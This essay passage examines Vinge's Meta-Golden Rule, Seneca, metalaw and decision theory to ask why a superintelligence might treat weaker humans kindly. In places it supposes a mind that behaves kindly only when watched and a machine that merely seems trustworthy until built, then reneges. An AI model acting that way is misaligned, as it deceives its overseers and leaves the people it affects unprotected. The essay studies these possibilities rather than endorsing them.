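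Memories would be easier to combine than traits and intentions. Parfit discussed the fusion of two people, and according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he thought the new person could keep memories from both lives, but could not be both an optimist and a pessimist, or intend both to go shopping and not to go. If the Io explorer wants to stay near Jupiter and the Europa explorer wants to go on to Saturn, the rejoined mind will remember wanting both and will have to choose, unless it splits again.

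In Vinge's terms neither explorer has lost, because both continue to participate. But the Io explorer may not want to go home. After ten years on a narrow link, it counts as a separate person under the bandwidth rule, so absorbing it by force would be something one person does to another. Vinge did not discuss consent. Awkwardly, his rule would also let the large mind end the explorer's separate standing just by widening the link.

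The two comparisons from nature and business are weaker than Vinge made them sound. Bacterial genes survive, but the cells that lose still die in enormous numbers. Few people die when a company fails, but only because its staff are separate people who can find other jobs. In both cases, information carries on. A mind that lost such a contest could carry on only as knowledge inside another mind, and whether that counts as survival is Parfit's question again. Vinge wrote only that this "need not be a cruel world". He still found it frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

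### Where this leaves the stay-behinds

Stay-behinds are in a worse position than the explorers because they have no high-bandwidth link to return to. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second, and even a million bits per second would feel like one bit per second to a mind that thought a million times faster than a human. Under the bandwidth rule, stay-behinds would always count as others, so a kindness that depended on shared selfhood would not extend to them.

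Vinge also hoped that humanity's successors would remember their roots, which would give unaltered humans a different protection. His own argument about immortality undermines this hope. If a great mind may feel little for the person it used to be, it has even less reason to care about strangers who resemble that person.

Vinge disagreed with the physicist Gregory Benford, who suggested in 1998 that minds beyond the Singularity would have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that such minds would quickly build their own infrastructure and have no great need of unaltered humans. If so, the stay-behinds would have little to bargain with for their safety.

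In the same set of replies, Vinge suggested that humans and superhumans might live side by side, as bacteria and humans do. Superhumans might also prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. Those who stayed behind would then be safe because nobody would want what they had. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe.

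Vinge came closest to an answer in a talk to an AI conference, where he argued that living things depend on one another at every level, and that machines might never lose some of their deficiencies compared with biological life (Vinge, 2010). Even if machines did become independent, he argued, they should welcome the presence of ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to any being and "Humans are the all-purpose backup". This argument works even across a narrow link, since it needs no fellow-feeling. But it is only a reason to keep some humans alive, which falls well short of the benign treatment on the wish list. A few thousand people in a reserve might be enough of a backup, or possibly frozen embryos and machines to raise them.

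In the same talk, Vinge asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and he thought finding or creating an answer might be the most important issue for long-term optimism. His 1996 essay had in effect assumed a favourable answer, in which ideas compete and the minds that hold them survive. If selection acts on whole minds instead, the minds that lose could still die.

Two years later, in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) said there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would be the first superhuman intelligence. Since it would be "profoundly human", he thought it would be well placed to guide later developments safely. When someone in the audience asked how, he admitted he was tempted not to answer, then said that people needed something as smart as a group mind partly to work out such questions. He had given a talk on group minds that summer, and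 its host explained in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that the term meant technologies that let ordinary people collaborate, not literal group minds like the Tines.

This picture is more hopeful for stay-behinds, because an unaltered person can join such a group with a keyboard. But unaltered people can stay only while the group gains from having them, and Vinge said in the same 2012 talk that when it comes to cognition, "biology doesn't have legs". If they eventually have nothing to add, they will depend on how stronger minds treat minds that are not part of them. Of Vinge's two hints of an ethics, only Good's rule covers that case.

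## Where does the Meta-Golden Rule come from, and why would a superior mind follow it?

No one has traced the source of the Meta-Golden Rule. Vinge clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s, but by 1993 people on the internet had pointed him only to related work by others on dealings with extraterrestrials. When he annotated his essay in 2003, he went back to Good's 1965 paper and praised other ideas in it, such as chess teams of humans and computers. He still had no reference for the rule, so it is probably not in that paper. Good may have said it in a talk, or Vinge may have misremembered who said it.

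### Seneca's slaves and Haley's aliens

The idea is much older than Good. In *On Master and Slave*, a letter from about AD 64, the Roman philosopher Seneca told his friend Lucilius how to live with his slaves. Richard Gummere translates the core of this advice as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters". Vinge's paraphrase differs only in using "superiors" instead of "betters". Good could have been adapting Seneca, but there is no direct evidence that he was.

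Seneca imagines a reader objecting, "But I have no master," and answers that the reader is still young and may yet have one. Croesus was a king and Hecuba a queen before they became captives. Seneca also describes Callistus, a slave whose master sold him off with a worthless lot. Callistus rose to power, and Seneca saw the former master standing in line at Callistus's door and failing to get in.

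Seneca also had a more practical reason. Slaves who could talk freely with their masters were ready to die for them, while cruel households gave rise to the saying "As many enemies as you have slaves." That reason applies only when inferiors can help or hurt their superiors. A mind far beyond ours might have nothing to hope for or fear from humans, so only the argument about changes of fortune carries over.

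The related work that Vinge did find was on "metalaw", a proposed body of law for dealings between humans and extraterrestrials. The American lawyer Andrew Haley presented it in Rome in 1956. According to a report in Time, he thought the Golden Rule might fail with "sapient beings different in kind". In *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, Robert Freitas (1977) writes that Haley feared that treating aliens as humans like to be treated could injure or even destroy them. Haley proposed doing unto others as they would have you do unto them. Vinge's note cites a 1980 article on metalaw by the engineer G. Harry Stine in the magazine *Analog*.

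Haley's correction matters for Good's rule because a superhuman mind that would gladly merge into something greater could follow the Meta-Golden Rule by absorbing humans who would rather stay as they are. Haley's version would protect them, but the critic S. W. Greenwood, quoted in Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), objects that it seems to require an astronaut to hand over his vehicle, equipment and crew to an alien who wants them.

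The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to fix such problems in 1970 with eleven rules based on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only in ways that could serve as a law for everyone. Fasan's rules give all intelligent races equal rights in principle and forbid harming another race, but they excuse a race from any duty that would amount to suicide. Under the rules, helping another race is ethical but not legally required. But neither Fasan nor Haley had a way to make a much stronger race comply.

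### The ethics that Good did publish

In his paper "Ethical Machines" (1982), Good suggested instead that a machine could study examples of conduct that people call ethical, infer one or more consistent systems of ethics from them, and work out the consequences. He counted this among the reasons not to fear an ultraintelligent machine. He thought such a machine would probably favour a Bayesian utilitarianism, choosing the action with the highest expected total welfare, given its estimates of how likely each outcome is. It would also have to decide how much weight to give animals.

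How the machine weighs the welfare of less intelligent creatures matters a great deal, because humans would be in the position of animals. If it decided that welfare counts in proportion to intelligence, people would count for little beside the machine itself. If it gave equal suffering equal weight, people would be safer, though a utilitarian machine might still sacrifice them for a larger gain elsewhere.

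Good's proposal also doesn't explain why a machine that worked out an ethical system would adopt it. A historian can reconstruct the values of ancient Sparta without wanting to live by them. Similarly, a machine that understood a humane ethics would still need a motive to be kind, unless it had also adopted that ethics.

### What the payoff would have to be

Even if the payoff is as hard to articulate as Vinge said, it is possible to write down how large it would have to be. Suppose kindness to inferiors costs a mind *c*, and kindness from a superior would be worth *B* to it. A superior exists with probability *q*, and the mind's own kindness raises the chance that this superior will be kind by *d*. Following the rule then pays if

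*q* × *d* × *B* > *c*.

With *c* = 1, *B* = 50 and *q* = 0.1, *d* must be more than 0.2, so the mind's kindness would have to raise the chance of a superior's kindness by more than twenty percentage points. If the superior's behaviour has no connection to the mind's own, *d* is zero and following the rule is never worthwhile, however large *B* is.

Ordinary reciprocity cannot supply *d*. Equals who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to behave well because each can return a favour or retaliate. An inferior can do neither, so any reward for treating it well would have to come from a third party higher up.

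The superior mind might have to give up very little, however. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output, so the mind could leave us our sunlight and still use all the rest. If it values its own survival under a superior as much as the sun's whole output, then with *q* at 0.1 the rule is worth following whenever *d* is above about one in 220 million.

Kindness would require more than giving up the sunlight, so it is less clearly worthwhile than that suggests. Humans left free might build a rival to the mind, and guarding against that would take a lot of resources. It is also hard to know whether such a tiny *d* is even positive, because some possible superiors might reward kindness to the weak, while others might consider it a waste of resources and treat the mind worse for it.

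### A superior who watches

The simplest way to make *d* positive is for the superior to see how a mind treats its inferiors and respond in kind. Freitas gives a crude example of how conduct towards strangers can matter. A society that destroys every alien ship it meets will someday attack a civilization too powerful for it and be destroyed. The society has a reason for restraint because it can't tell in advance which strangers are weak.

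Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, develops a much more ambitious version. The "cosmic host" is the being or beings, whatever they are, whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways it could. Humans might live in someone else's simulation, an infinite universe would contain very advanced civilizations, and there might be a god.

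The host could influence minds it does not directly control by modeling how they behave, then acting accordingly in places they care about. It could also leave them alone for now and deal with them later, as some religions expect God to do with souls after death. If the host cared about kindness to the weak, either method could make *d* large.

Bostrom does not claim that the host would care about this. He lists several ways cosmic norms might weigh different parties, including one vote per person and one vote per joule of free energy. The second would give humans almost no say. His advice is mainly about how humans should treat the host. He thinks they may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms, and that it may be wrong for them to insist on their own at all costs. The 2026 essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on assumptions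 that need better support, including that advanced minds would come to think alike.

A mind that is kind only because someone may be watching would also pass a test, even though a superior would presumably want to know how it behaves when it feels safe. Bostrom suggests that the host may examine how a mind reached its decision as well as what it decided, and adds that "Game theory may be morally suspect." If so, a mind that worked out Vinge's missing payoff and was kind for that reason might do worse than one that had never thought about it.

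### Minds that reason alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described how minds might cooperate without contact, an idea he called superrationality. He asked twenty friends to choose once, by letter, whether to cooperate or defect. Each friend's choice applied to all nineteen pairings with the others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing.

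A player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. But Hofstadter argued that good reasoners facing the same problem would reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that works best if everyone picks it. If all twenty players had cooperated, each would have earned $57, against $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

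A mind deciding how to treat its inferiors could reason as Hofstadter did. Its own superior faces the same sort of decision about how to treat it. If the two reason alike, they will decide alike, even without communicating, and the mind is better off if both decide to be kind. In "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" (2017), Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning to minds so far apart that they could never interact.

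Philosophers disagree about whether such a correlation is a reason to act. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* describes the two main positions as they apply to the ordinary Golden Rule. Causal decision theory recommends whatever action will probably cause the best outcome, so a correlation with a superior who isn't watching gives no reason to act, and *d* is zero. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that goes with the best expected outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome, so *d* can be positive.

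The difference *d* can even be fairly large. Suppose a mind considers every possible share of rule-following minds equally likely and treats its own decision as the first observation. The chance that its superior is kind is then two thirds if the mind itself is kind and one third if it is unkind. So *d* is one third, which is large enough to make following the rule worthwhile in the example above. But if the mind has already seen *n* others decide, *d* falls to 1/(*n* + 3). After only three observations it is one sixth, which is too small.

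This calculation assumes that a mind and its superior come from the same population, but they may have very little in common. Bostrom illustrated the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains were almost identical compared with the range of possible minds. Hofstadter's friends were at least that similar, and they still split fourteen to six. Very different minds can agree when an argument is compelling enough, as people and computers agree about proofs, but not even all the humans who have studied the argument for superrationality accept it.

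Minds that do reason alike might also settle on a narrower rule than Good's. A superintelligence could decide to be kind only to other superintelligences and expect the same from its superiors, excluding the minds below its own level as people have often done.

*Message to Any Future AI* offers another argument from decision theory, based on a story known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he is going to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he has no selfish reason to pay. But the driver is good at reading people, so she will give him the ride only if he really would pay.

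People deciding whether to build a superior mind are in the driver's position. They would be its inferiors, but they can help it first by building it, so a kind of reciprocity is possible after all. However, people can't yet read AI systems as well as the driver reads faces. A machine that only seemed trustworthy would get built and could then refuse to return the favor.

Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, also appeals to future AIs to be "nice" to Earth-based life. The letter leaves open what impartial arguments for niceness exist, and whether minds with very different concepts and values could understand them. The same uncertainty applies to superrationality, which works only between minds that recognise the same argument.

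### Intelligence without kindness

Many writers on AI doubt that greater intelligence would make a mind kinder. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways this might happen: kindness to humans might be useful to the machine, the machine might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely unless designers arranged for it.

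Cannon's summary of a talk by Fox, in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), gives the main problem with the first. Kindness is useful to an agent that others can monitor, punish and reward, but humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. A machine could also harm people without hating them. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the threat to a machine's indifference.

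These are good reasons not to expect kindness from intelligence alone, but a superintelligence could still benefit from following the rule. Someone other than humans could meet Fox's condition, since a superior might well be able to monitor and punish a superintelligence. Even an indifferent machine would have reason to avoid punishment that threatened its survival, because it can achieve almost any goal better if it survives. Whether following the rule would benefit it would again depend on *q* and *d*.

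For the highest mind, *q* is zero, so if it knows it is the highest, it gains nothing by following the rule. If the second-highest mind knows that its only superior has no reason to be kind, then it has no reason to be kind either, and so on down. The rule gives the lower minds a reason to be kind only if the highest mind is kind for some other reason, or if no mind can be sure that it is the highest.

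Seneca's answer to the man without a master relies on that kind of uncertainty. A superintelligence might one day meet or build its own superior, or it might be living in a simulation without knowing it. But Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons for following norms may depend on ignorance, so a better-informed civilization may lose those reasons. The most powerful minds would probably also be the best informed, so they might have the least reason to follow the rule, even though humans most need them to follow it.

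### What human conduct could show

Vinge suggested only that our ability to follow the rule might be a sign that such kindness is plausible, not that following it benefits the follower. On this reading, human conduct is evidence about what powerful minds tend to be like. Our conduct need not influence any of those minds, so even a causal decision theorist could accept the claim.

The earlier calculation shows roughly how strong such evidence might be. For someone who starts with no idea how many powerful minds follow the rule, learning that one species does would raise the chance that the next mind does too from one half to two thirds, while learning that the species does not would lower it to one third. Human success would also show that such kindness is possible, even in a creature that evolved through competition.

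So far, humans have mostly treated their inferiors badly. In *What success looks like for animals*, jlmasterson writes that humans kill billions of animals every day, many after a life of mutilation or confinement in tiny cages. Even Seneca wrote, in the same letter that contains his rule, that "only dumb animals need the thong."

Human plans for weaker aliens were often no kinder. In 1963, Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Ivan Vlasic recommended colonizing places thinly inhabited "by people of inferior culture", according to a table of proposed metalaws in Freitas. They thought inhabitants who had not learned to make full use of their resources had lost an opportunity. A superhuman civilization could think the same of humans for not making full use of the sun.

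There is some evidence on the other side. Many people give up meat or support sanctuaries for animals that will never repay them. Seneca's contemporaries thought it degrading to dine with a slave, and countries around the world have since abolished legal slavery. But slaves could revolt and argue for their own freedom, so abolition is a weaker precedent for kindness to creatures that can do neither.

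A superintelligence that people built would probably learn from human conduct, as Good expected, so it would not be an independent example of a powerful mind. An article on the Golden Rule, AI and animals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted that the leading AI companies' missions and principles focused on helping humans. The way people treat animals is consistent with two lessons a machine might learn. One is that humans matter and other animals matter much less, in which case the machine would treat people well. The other is that a more intelligent species may use less intelligent ones as it likes.
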